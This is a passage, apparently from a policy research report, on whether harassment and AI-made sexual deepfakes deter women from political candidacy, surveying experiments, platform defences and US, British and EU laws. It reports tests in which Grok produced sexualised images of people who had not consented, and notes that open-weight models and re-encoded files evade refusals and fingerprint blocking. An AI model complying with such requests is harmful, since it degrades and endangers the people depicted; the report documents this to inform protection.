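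*Why women don't aspire to run for office* (Nielsen, 2026), a Danish doctoral thesis, used focus groups with 28 young women from the youth wings of political parties. These women were closer to being candidates than people who only have a strong interest in politics. Most found sexist abuse and other unequal treatment discouraging. One said she would "rather keep my opinions to myself" than have people call her names. Others said unfair treatment made them angry and more determined.

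Several of these women saw work inside the party as a way to influence politics without becoming a target. Someone who makes that choice will still be a party member and may run other people's campaigns, so the loss would appear only in the list of candidates, not in a survey of political engagement.

Abuse of well-known politicians can also discourage people who see them as role models. In a Dutch report from WO=MEN, a gender-equality network, women of colour described how the hatred directed at Sylvana Simons and Kauthar Bouchallikht, two former politicians some of them admired, affected them. The women with children put protecting their families before ambition.

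### People who never consider standing

Most experiments on deterrence recruit ordinary citizens rather than likely candidates. In these experiments, seeing abuse has usually had little effect on participants' willingness to run.

Pedersen, Thau and Petersen (2025), in *Exposure to Online Abuse of Politicians Does Not Scare Citizens Away*, divided 2,000 Danes into three groups. One saw real abusive messages to politicians, including sexist insults and violent threats; another saw mild criticism; and the third saw no messages. Participants found the abuse almost completely unacceptable, rating it 0.7 out of 10 on average. But seeing it didn't make women or men less willing to stand in local elections or take part in politics in other ways.

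A British experiment, *Part of the Job?* (2024), also found that abusive Twitter comments generally did little to put people off political office, though sexist comments did discourage women. Participants already expected candidates to be treated very badly online, so reading a few more abusive comments may not have changed their expectations.

Nielsen got a different result when she asked about other people. In her experiment with 3,224 Danes, some read a news article in which a politician described online harassment. Women who read it were 6.6 percentage points more likely to advise an imaginary friend against running for office. Men who read it mentioned harassment more often in their advice but were no more likely to advise against running; one told his friend to ignore the hate and run anyway.

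In Nielsen's experiment, sexualised harassment put people off no more than other harassment did, even though they rated it as more severe. This seems to conflict with the British result, but the two experiments asked different questions, and Nielsen varied only a few words in messages that were already harsh. The messages may have been bad enough without sexualised wording that adding it made no further difference.

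*Threats of Violence and Political Ambition* (Bondeli, 2024) found the same contrast between people's own plans and their advice to others. In a survey of 4,582 Americans, 49 percent said safety was a very or extremely important concern when they thought about running. Money and privacy each concerned 63 percent. On average, participants guessed that almost four in ten local politicians had received death threats against themselves or their families. The best available estimate, from a survey of mayors, was about two in ten. Women, queer people and people of colour guessed higher than others.

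Bondeli then told a random half of the participants about the lower estimate. Among those who had guessed too high, this raised willingness to run by only about 0.02 points on a four-point scale. It raised support for a friend who wanted to run by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the effect on support was nearly twice as large when the friend was a woman.

Bondeli gave people a reason to become more willing to run, and their ambition had plenty of room to rise, so the fact that most people have little political ambition to lose can't explain his result. A simpler explanation is that most people have several reasons not to run, so removing one isn't enough.

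The effects on advice may matter more than they seem to, because hardly anyone runs for office without help from family and friends, who may have to look after children or live with the same threats. If abuse makes a woman's partner and closest friends less supportive, it could keep her out of politics even if she isn't afraid herself.

People with little interest in politics may also react differently from those who follow it. Alizade and colleagues included them in the last of their three surveys, and the warning about crime seemed to reduce political ambition among the women in this group. The evidence is only suggestive, but if the effect is real, fewer women will ever consider running for office, which Alizade and colleagues call a "pipeline problem".

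### Resilient incumbents and missing candidates

Jarman's explanation for the resilience of women legislators is the selection effect: women who expect sexist abuse and can't tolerate it never stand.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men would stand for election if there were no abuse. Women expect worse abuse than men, so more of them decide not to stand. One in six of those who stand wins a seat.

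| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would stand if there were no abuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay out because they expect abuse | 400 | 100 |
| Stand for election | 600 | 900 |
| Win a seat | 100 | 150 |
| Leave office because of abuse | 5 | 15 |

Abuse kept 400 women and 100 men from standing, which cut women's share of the candidates from 50 to 40 percent. A study of the 250 winners would leave these people out. It would find that abuse drove out 5 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men, making women look twice as resilient. Men leave at a higher rate because those who couldn't tolerate abuse were less likely to expect it than women who couldn't tolerate it, so more of them stood. The departures would raise women's share of the seats from 40 to 41 percent.

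Bondeli warns of a similar problem in research on likely candidates. Party members and people who attend campaign training have often knocked on doors or argued about politics online, so they have some idea of how unpleasant it can be and may already have taken the abuse into account. If so, telling them about it again will have little effect, even if the abuse has put off many people who would otherwise have joined them.

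The selection argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because people can say that abuse drives women out if they leave and that it has already put off others if they stay. Jarman's data fit the argument but can't confirm it, because they include nobody who decided not to enter politics. Women in office may also cope well for other reasons. Training groups teach them to secure their accounts, let staff handle social media and get help from other women.

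Testing the argument requires evidence about people outside politics, and the existing evidence is mixed. The possible effect on less interested German women fits the argument, but the Danish experiment by Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that abuse puts off women in the general public. However, if the Danish participants already expected abuse, as those in the British experiment did, that expectation may have put some of them off long before they took part.

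### Why intentions and actions differ

Many more politicians say they have considered leaving because of abuse than actually leave. They may be sincere, since someone can seriously think about quitting on the evening a threat arrives and feel differently months later, when it is time to decide. They may also stay because leaving would mean losing a salary, disappointing supporters and abandoning unfinished work.

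People can also understate how much abuse affects them. In Nielsen's experiment, men who read about a politician's harassment became less likely to rate social media comments as a reason not to run. Some may have been expressing defiance, which is easy in a survey because answering carries no danger. They might reconsider if they faced actual abuse that their children could read.

Most citizens also answer questions about running for office without having faced the decision. Only 28 of the people in Bondeli's survey, about 0.6 percent, had run for office. In practice, the decision may depend on whether a local party asks someone to stand and how that person's family reacts. Survey respondents answer on a screen, minutes after reading a few insults, without either of these influences.

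Alizade and colleagues tried to get closer to real behaviour by letting participants click through to information about becoming a candidate. The warning about political crime did not affect women's clicks more than men's. A click is better evidence than a stated intention, but it still takes almost no effort. Official candidate lists record real decisions but not the reasons for them, so researchers need to link the lists to surveys of the same people.

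### Does the evidence apply to AI-made abuse?

Most of these studies did not examine AI-generated fakes. Jarman studied only the text of tweets, collected until February 2023, months after easy-to-use image generators reached the public. The data on German party lists end in 2021. The experiments in Denmark and Britain used written messages or a news article, and those in Germany and the United States used information about crimes and threats. The main exception is the American experiment described earlier, with 1,904 people, in which a sexual fake of an invented politician had no detectable effect on viewers' ambition.

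There are good reasons to think sexual fakes deter people more than insults do. They are more intimate, and they can reach a target's children, parents or employer. They are also harder to get rid of, because anyone with a copy can post it again after the target leaves politics. Håkansson adds that people judge women more harshly than men over sexual matters, so a sexual smear can do a woman more damage.

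Some of the ways women cope with written abuse also don't work against fakes. A politician can have her staff read hostile comments so that she never sees them, but that doesn't help when a neighbour has a fake picture of her on his phone.

The selection argument gives another reason for caution. Women who entered politics in 2016 may have accepted that strangers would insult them online, but few could have expected that anyone with a photograph would be able to make realistic pornography of them. Their resilience to hostile tweets doesn't show that they can tolerate sexual fakes, and women now deciding whether to stand have to take both into account.

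However, sexual fakes are only one addition to a job that many people already consider unpleasant, and they can't deter someone who has already ruled out politics because of threats and insults. The British participants expected the worst before they saw any abuse, and Nielsen found that harassment was no more of a deterrent when it was sexual.

Targets and parties may also adapt. A party that has dealt with one fake can have a statement, a lawyer and a contact at each platform ready before the next campaign. As fakes become more familiar, people may learn to doubt them and sympathise with the person depicted. This could reduce targets' fear of losing an election or a job, though it would help less with humiliation.

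Publicity about fakes could also discourage people from seeking office. Bondeli's participants overestimated the risk of death threats, and people may overestimate the risk of deepfakes too. A woman who sees only the headline figures from the audits of deepfake sites may not realise how few live images the researchers found. Accurate figures might make her friends and family more supportive, even if they do little to increase her own ambition.

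On balance, the existing research is a better guide to how AI-made abuse affects people who only hear about it than to how it affects its targets. To someone deciding whether to stand, a news story about a deepfake of a politician is one more example of what might happen. But being the woman depicted in a sexual deepfake may be unlike anything in these studies, so evidence from hostile tweets can't rule out that such fakes drive many of their targets out of politics.

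### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would need to start before anyone decides to stand. Researchers could recruit people whom local parties have approached about running, along with party members, community volunteers and some people with little interest in politics. They would ask these people what abuse they expect and how likely they are to stand, then check official candidate lists over several elections to see who stood. Those who decided not to stand would matter most, and researchers should interview them soon after the decision, before they forget or revise their reasons.

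The researchers would also need to record abuse as it happens and sort it into sexual fakes, other AI-made material, written threats and ordinary insults. With participants' permission, they could search deepfake sites for their names and faces. They could then compare people who became targets with others of similar experience, visibility and ambition.

Even a large study might include few targets. At the rate for women in the European Parliament, one in 35, a study of 2,000 women would include fewer than 60 with sexual fakes of them online. The real number would probably be lower, since most participants would be much less well known. Several countries would have to pool their data to learn much about how targets react.

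Researchers could test whether harassment keeps people out of office by randomly offering protection, since it would be unethical to make deepfakes of randomly chosen candidates to see who gives up. Half of the people parties approach about standing would get monitoring for fakes, help with takedowns, legal advice and someone to call after a threat. If more people in this half stood for election than in the other, fear of abuse or its consequences had probably been holding some of them back.

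If 20 percent of people stand for office without the package and 25 percent with it, the study would need about 1,100 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect five percentage points larger for women than for men would take roughly four times as many people, or close to 9,000 in total.

A third group could get a package that covers only AI-made fakes, which would help separate the fear of deepfakes from the fear of everything else. Offering this protection might alert people to a danger they hadn't considered and discourage some of them. The researchers could check for that by asking people, before and after the offer, what abuse they expect.

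## How platforms and AI companies respond

Technology companies already offer some of the protection that such a study would test. They can refuse to make a fake, cut nudifiers off from customers, look for a politician's face in new videos, block copies of a known image, take down what people report, and drop pages from search results. These measures work mostly on large public platforms and do much less about private messages, small foreign websites and open-weight models on a harasser's own computer.

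### Refusal by the AI model

An AI company can stop its tools from giving users sexual fakes by blocking certain words in requests, training the model to decline, or checking the finished picture before the user sees it. Potential targets don't have to enrol, so these measures protect poll workers and prime ministers equally.

Companies' stated rules on this are similar, but their products behave very differently. In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. It complied with 45 of the first 55 requests, including 17 in which the reporter said the aim was to degrade the person. In a second round about two weeks later, it complied with 29 of 43. The fall from 82 to 67 percent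 could be due to chance.

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so Grok's failures were technically avoidable. The reporters asked for images of private individuals, not politicians, in bikinis and humiliating poses, and didn't request full nudity. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier investigation which found that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis.

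Before these tests, X had limited Grok's image editing to paying users and then announced on 14 January that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes this block as worldwide. The Reuters reporters found that it reduced the flood of images from Grok's public account on X, but that the chatbot still produced them.

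Later checks found the same weakness. In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-made sexual images and videos, according to NCOSE (2026), a US group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. X's safety account responded that it strictly prohibited using its tools to undress real people. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok creations, and dozens led to sexualised material. The women depicted included the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and some videos showed women in little clothing held in a giant man's fist. The pages carried no dates, so some could have predated the restrictions. They became unavailable after WIRED asked about them.

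Refusals also cover less outside sexual content, as the Brennan Center's tests with false election material showed.

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can avoid refusals. The model's makers can remove nude pictures from its training data before release, but users can then train it further on nude pictures of their own. Ding and Suresh point out that blocking words doesn't work against nudifiers, because the user uploads a photograph instead of typing a request. Some nudifiers mark their output as fake, so rules requiring labels on AI images would change very little.

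### Cutting off nudifiers

Companies that don't make nudifiers can still make them harder to find and less profitable. App stores can remove them, platforms can reject their advertisements, and payment firms can stop processing their payments. These measures aren't specific to politics, but they could help a councillor whose harasser has no technical skill.

Platforms often have rules but do little to enforce them. Apple and Google ban nudifier apps from their stores, yet *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found the stores' advertising and recommendation systems still leading people to them. By June, searches by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue no longer found the apps, so large companies can evidently remove them when they try, though new ones may appear under different names.

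Advertising is harder for outsiders to check. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, asked several platforms for data to study how people promote nudifiers. X refused in 2025, saying the group hadn't shown a connection to the risks covered by EU law, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

A provider can close a whole website by withdrawing its service. MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025 after losing what it called a critical service provider, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites that host sexual deepfakes. They used activity in other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the law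 and the closure. Over the following months, actual deepfake activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites, and they found no sign that the sites were taking fakes down.

They interpret this as users moving elsewhere. That seems likely for some users, but activity on one of the sites started rising before either event. AI image tools were also improving throughout the period, which would increase posts of AI fakes but have little effect on posts of other pornography. The study can't show whether growth on the three sites replaced all the activity lost when MrDeepFakes closed, so the total may still have fallen. But the closure clearly didn't deter users of the remaining sites.

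Payment bans have a similar weakness. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that sites can turn to cryptocurrency or less scrupulous advertising networks. The bans also take no income from hobbyists who make fakes for free.

### Looking for a politician's face

In March 2026 YouTube began offering likeness detection to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The system scans new uploads for AI-made versions of an enrolled person's face. The person can watch any match and ask for its removal, and YouTube then decides whether the video breaks its privacy rules. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says that "detection does not guarantee removal" and that the company will continue to protect parody and satire.

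YouTube's likeness detection saves politicians some of the work of searching for fakes of themselves. To enrol, they must submit a video selfie and a government identity document, and approval can take up to five days, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Government Officials, Journalists, and Political Candidates*. That is too slow for a candidate who applies after a fake appears in the last week of a campaign, so parties would need to enrol candidates early. Poll workers don't obviously belong to any of the groups in the pilot.

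The tool looks for faces, so it isn't designed to catch a cloned voice played over other footage. It also covers only YouTube, while many of the worst sexual fakes circulate on pornography sites or in private chats. Researchers could measure how well it works by uploading harmless fakes of enrolled politicians who agree to take part.

Meta began testing facial recognition in 2024 to catch scam advertisements that misuse the faces of public figures. That system targets fraud, so it wouldn't help a mayor whose face appears in an abusive post.

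### Blocking known images by fingerprint

StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, blocks copies of intimate images. The person depicted selects the image on their phone or computer, and software there calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash. Only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of new uploads, review any match and remove the image if it breaks their rules.

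PDQ, one of the methods StopNCII uses for photographs, works roughly like this:

1. It shrinks the picture to a small grid of brightness values.
2. It measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in the grid.
3. It records a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The resulting string of 256 digits is far too short to store the photograph. A smaller or more compressed copy gives nearly the same string, so platforms commonly treat two strings as a match if they differ in no more than 31 digits. Cropping or a heavy filter can change more digits than that. Videos are easier to disguise because StopNCII uses a method called MD5 for them, which matches only identical files. Saving a video again in a different format gives it a new fingerprint.

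By late 2025, StopNCII.org held fingerprints for 2 million images from more than 785,000 cases, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Those figures count submissions, so they don't show how many uploads the platforms blocked. Participating platforms included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, X and Bluesky. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reports that Google is adopting the fingerprints too.

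Politicians can use StopNCII like any other adult, and it accepts deepfakes. But they must have a copy of the image, which is impossible if it's circulating in a group chat they've never seen. They also have to submit it themselves, so a candidate can't have campaign staff do it. The image must be nude, partly nude or sexual, which excludes most violent fakes, as well as non-sexual smears like the one of Meena Majeed in Pakistan.

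Generative AI also makes fingerprints easier to evade. Unlike someone sharing a stolen photograph, someone with a nudifier can make a new image with a new fingerprint whenever a platform blocks the last one.

Meta plans to use StopNCII to give other companies the fingerprints of images it has removed from its own apps. Victims would then no longer have to find every image first. But a wrong decision by Meta could spread to other platforms unless their reviewers caught it.

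### Removal after a report

Tests in 2024 found that reporting content often did not get it removed. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers led by Qiwei Li uploaded 50 AI-made nude images to X and reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours but none of the others in more than three weeks.

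The images were of the same kind, so the difference must be due to how they were reported. US law gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints but, at the time, had no equivalent for intimate images. Few politicians can file copyright complaints, because the rights to a portrait usually belong to the photographer or an employer.

In the same year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported to Instagram 1,000 abusive comments on posts by ten women in US politics, five from each main party. Some comments threatened death or rape. A week later, 926 of the 1,000 were still up.

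Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. A candidate can authorise someone else, such as a member of campaign staff, to make the report. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report such images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account.

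Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting steps on seven large platforms between February and May. None gave a clear timeline for a decision, though X promised an answer after "a few days". Snapchat asked people to report the same image twice, in the app and on a web form. TikTok and X said that a reported post would disappear from the feed of the person who reported it but stay visible to others during the review, so voters could still see a fake after a candidate had reported it.

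These reviews checked the forms but didn't test whether a report leads to removal. Repeating the 2024 audit on X could show whether the new duty has made a difference. The removals after WIRED's enquiries in June are poor evidence that it has, since most victims don't have a magazine enquiring on their behalf. Advocates expect it will take court cases to make companies comply properly, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026).

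In May the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent warnings to 12 nudifier websites that gave people no way to request removal, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports. Victims can complain to the agency if a platform misses the removal deadline, but an anonymous operator abroad may ignore both the victim and the agency.

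Private messaging remains the hardest gap to close. Encrypted services such as WhatsApp can't read messages as they pass between users, and StopNCII's fingerprints don't apply there. A recipient can report a fake, but the people forwarding it have little reason to. The fakes of Cara Hunter and Gráinne Seoige both spread through private messages.

The 48-hour duty also covers only intimate images. A video of an election official being shot, or a racist caricature of a council leader, stays up for as long as the platform's own rules and moderators allow.

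### Removal from search results

When a website ignores removal requests, a search engine can still make its pages harder to find. On Google, the person depicted can use a form with an option for content that falsely shows them in a sexual act. Harlan and colleagues list three conditions for removal: the image must show the person nude, in a sexual act or in an intimate state; they must not have consented to it; and they must not be getting paid for it.

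Removing a page from Google's search results is one of the few measures that work against small offshore hosts, because Google has to obey laws that those hosts can ignore. However, the page stays online, and anyone who knows the address can still open it. Shultz and colleagues add that the EU's right to erasure works for one web address and one person at a time, which is laborious for a politician whose name appears on dozens of pages.

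Search engines can also keep listing a website after the authorities seize it, as happened with CFake. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a seized domain. That would be an easy improvement with little risk to free speech, since the links no longer lead to anything.

Even finding the right form can be difficult. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, which found that advertisements for paid services can push the free forms down the search results. Some of those services don't specialise in sexual fakes.

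### Satire and fast removal

Shorter removal deadlines give platforms less time to check whether a report is true. According to the technology news site Techdirt (2026), civil society groups warned Congress that the removal requirement was open to abuse. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told Indicator that the law creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Platforms risk large fines for leaving an illegal image up, but the law protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith.

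Powerful people could take advantage of the law. Donald Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use it for himself, saying that nobody gets treated worse online. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with platforms close to the government facing few consequences. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, objected that the law has no safeguards against false complaints.

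Harlan and colleagues think platforms should remove pictures first and check them afterwards, because leaving up real abuse does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful picture, which the platform can restore on appeal. Once people have saved and forwarded a sexual fake, removing it later doesn't delete those copies. Critics can answer that the US law doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal, and that a joke restored after the election has lost most of its point.

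Sexual images are rarely necessary to criticise a politician. One exception came in July 2025, when the cartoon series *South Park* broadcast a realistic deepfake of a naked Trump wandering through a desert. Many people would call that satire of a president, but a rushed moderator might treat it like any other nude fake. False reports about clothed caricatures are probably a bigger danger, because such caricatures are far more common. A right to a quick appeal and penalties for knowingly false reports would deal with much of this problem without delaying the removal of real abuse.

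Rules for fakes that aren't sexual are harder to write. An exception for parody protects legitimate ridicule, but a harasser can call anything a parody. The clips of Arooj Shah, the Oldham council leader, could pass as mockery of a politician, but they were also racist. YouTube judges each request individually, which allows for such differences but takes time and leaves the decision to a private company.

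Platforms can sometimes protect both the satire and its target by moderating the comments. A platform could have removed the remark about bullets under the cartoon of Helen Blackburn, the Queensland mayor, without restricting the cartoonist.

The argument over wrongful and slow removals would be easier to settle with figures on how often each happens. The US law doesn't require platforms to cover intimate images in their transparency reports, so outsiders may never learn how many removal requests were false or how long platforms took to act on the genuine ones.

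## How the laws of different countries respond

The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove a sexual fake within 48 hours of a report. Other laws make it a crime to publish or create one, let victims sue, ban nudifiers, or add penalties for intimidating candidates and election staff. Most of these rules are meant to protect anyone targeted by sexual fakes, including politicians. Far fewer laws deal specifically with violent or racist fakes.

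The table lists the main American and British measures. The American entries come from the text of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The British entries come from the UK Parliament's papers on the *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) and from three UK government papers: *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), *Harassment and intimidation* (2026) and a 2022 announcement of that year's Elections Act.

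| Country | Measure | Trigger | Deadline or penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crime of publishing a sexual fake | Publishing a realistic fake of an adult without consent, with harm intended or caused | Up to 2 years in prison | In force since May 2025 |
| United States | Crime of threatening to publish one | A threat meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress | Up to 18 months in prison | In force since May 2025 |
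| United States | Removal by platforms | A valid written request from the person shown or their representative | 48 hours | In force since May 2026 |
| Britain | Removal by platforms | A report of a non-consensual intimate image | 48 hours | Enacted in 2026 |
| Britain | Ban on nudifiers | Making, adapting, supplying or offering one | Criminal offence | Enacted in 2026 |
| Britain | Image deletion order | A conviction for intimate image abuse | The court must give reasons if it makes no order | Enacted in 2026 |
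| Britain | Ban from elected office | A conviction for intimidating a candidate, campaigner or office-holder | 5 years | Enacted in 2022; a bill would add electoral staff as victims |
| Britain | Tougher sentences | An offence that involves abusing candidates, campaigners, office-holders or electoral staff | A heavier sentence | Bill in the House of Lords |

### Publishing a fake

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", which means an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

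- the person did not consent to publication;
- the image shows nothing that the person had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm; and
- a reasonable person looking at the whole image couldn't tell it from a real one.

The definition covers every kind of software, so prosecutors don't have to show that the maker used AI rather than Photoshop. But a fake must be indistinguishable from a real image, which excludes many of the fakes that politicians face, including the cruder ones in Stephan's collection. The offence also wouldn't cover sharing a real pornographic clip of someone else and falsely claiming that it shows a candidate, which is what the early reports describe in Cara Hunter's case.

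The "public concern" condition is less predictable for politicians than for private citizens. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, links it to Supreme Court free-speech rulings, in which public concern includes any matter of political or social interest to the community. A defendant could argue that a picture of a congresswoman qualifies. That argument should fail for an ordinary sexual fake, which is unrelated to how she does her job, but might succeed for satire such as *South Park*'s deepfake of a naked Trump.

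Congress also didn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service points out that a court could decide that sending an image to one other person doesn't count, and that US courts may resolve ambiguity in criminal law in the defendant's favour. In a case about a different part of communications law, at least one federal court took a broader view that included Twitter's direct messages. This uncertainty matters because the images of Hunter and Gráinne Seoige reached voters through private messages.

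Threatening to publish a fake is a separate crime. Someone who threatens to post a fake nude unless a candidate withdraws breaks the law even if they never post it. The maximum sentence is six months shorter than for threatening to publish a real image.

Italy's law is broader in that the fake needn't be sexual. Since October 2025, article 612-quater of the Italian penal code has made it a crime, with one to five years in prison, to spread AI-falsified images, videos or voices of someone without their consent if the fakes are likely to deceive people and cause unjust harm. The offence can cover a cloned voice or a fake confession of fraud, but not an obvious fake.

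Italy's deepfake offence normally requires a complaint from the victim, which is a problem for victims who fear publicity or don't know the fake exists. Prosecutors can act without one if the target is a public authority and the attack relates to their duties. A mayor may fall under this exception, but a first-time candidate with no office would usually have to complain.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime to share sexual fakes publicly if doing so is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law. Under the directive, targeting someone because they are a public representative can also justify a heavier sentence.

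### Making a fake

The Take It Down Act doesn't punish people who make a sexual fake of an adult and keep it to themselves. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create such a fake without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, as people do on forums like 4chan.

Adults in three countries rated making a fake almost as harmful as sharing it, which is a good argument for punishing creation. But police will seldom learn about an image that never leaves its maker's computer, so a law against creation is probably most useful after an image has leaked, when investigators can show who made it but not who first posted it.

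The British government also planned to make creating or sharing these images a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, according to BusinessCloud. Platforms have to act to prevent priority offences rather than just respond to reports.

Another common problem is that victims discover the images late. The UK government has extended the time limit for prosecuting several of the less serious intimate image offences, including sharing. Prosecutors can now bring a case up to three years after the offence, as long as they do so within six months of having enough evidence. This would help a candidate who learns about an image only after the election.

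### The right to sue

The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026. It would let someone shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Semblen's bill tracker, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Courts could also order the defendant to pay the victim's legal fees and delete the images.

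In 2022, Congress created a similar right to sue for people whose real intimate images are shared without their consent, but it is unclear whether that law covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would explicitly cover them, including those labeled as fake.

Some of the bill's details would suit politicians. Victims would have ten years from discovering the image to sue, so a candidate could wait until after an election. Judges could seal the court papers and let victims use a pseudonym. That would reduce the risk of drawing attention to the fake, which worried Hunter's party.

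As of 2 December 2026 the House had not voted on the bill, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 when the current Congress ends. Semblen found only eight members of Congress on record in favour of it and none against. The other 525 had taken no public position that it could quote. DeFrank (2026), in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, reports that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a sponsor in the House, blames the delay on her name being on the bill. She has an obvious interest in that explanation, but disagreement over the bill's contents isn't the cause, since the Senate passed it without objection more than ten months ago.

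Even if the bill passes, victims will need to know whom to sue, and some, like Hunter, don't. A court could award $150,000 against a teenager with no savings, but the victim would be unlikely to collect it. The bill might mainly affect people who run profitable sites or sell fakes to order, provided they live somewhere an American court can reach.

### Duties to remove images

The American and British removal rules both set a 48-hour deadline, but they differ in which copies platforms must look for. A US platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies" of a reported image. The British duty covers content that is the same or "substantially the same", according to a UK government paper. A fake that is cropped and reposted may therefore fall outside the American rule but not the British one.

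The British rule also covers search engines, according to *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The American Act applies to sites and apps that mainly carry material from their users, or that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. That definition doesn't obviously include search engines, and the Act explicitly excludes email.

The American removal rule probably covers fakes, but the Act's wording leaves some doubt. The criminal part of the Act refers separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only the former. A platform could argue that Congress left fakes out on purpose. The Congressional Research Service also sets out the stronger opposing argument, that the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. On that reading, platforms might even have to remove crude fakes, because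 only the definition of a forgery requires realism.

Platforms might also claim protection under Section 230, the US law that shields them from many lawsuits over what users post. The Take It Down Act doesn't specify how the two laws interact, and companies have had mixed success using this defence against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The FTC enforces the American rule. *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (FOX 5 DC, 2026) reports that the agency's chairman wrote to more than a dozen companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, the week before the deadline. The agency then opened a website where victims can report a platform that ignored a valid request or has no process for making one (FTC, 2026).

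British penalties are heavier on paper. Companies face fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, and Britain could block their services, according to UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026). Osborne Clarke adds that people can be held personally criminally liable if they fail to comply with a formal decision on intimate images by Ofcom, the communications regulator. These penalties will not deter someone who runs a small anonymous site and has no staff or revenue in Britain.

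The EU has no fixed deadline. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks including gender-based violence and harm to public debate. Shultz and colleagues point out that most of the sites they audited are too small to have that duty and only have to respond to reports. Many also operate from outside the EU.

EU data protection law looks stricter. Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician violates it, because the maker is processing sensitive personal data without a lawful basis. They apply the same reasoning to gateway pages, which laws on intimate images may not cover. But enforcement largely depends on complaints. The law also requires many foreign operators to appoint a representative in the EU, but authorities can rarely force them to.

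### Bans on nudifiers

Banning the tools could prevent abuse before anyone has to find or report an image. Britain's 2026 Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool that can generate fake intimate images. Read literally, the wording in the government's summary could cover even a general-purpose image model that somebody else adapted to make nudes, so the law's reach depends heavily on how prosecutors and courts apply it.

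The EU agreed its own ban on nudifier apps in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Shultz and colleagues still described as "impending" in October. They want the package to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models too, and they want app stores, payment firms and web hosts to have a duty to check whom they serve. The last proposal seems the most promising, because nudifiers rely on ordinary companies that regulators can find.

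Prosecutors can act against nudifiers without a new law. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifier websites in August 2024, and the total had reached 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiners*). The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that ten websites had closed and that one company, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. Visitors could still move to other sites or run an open-weight model at home.

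### Threats and intimidation

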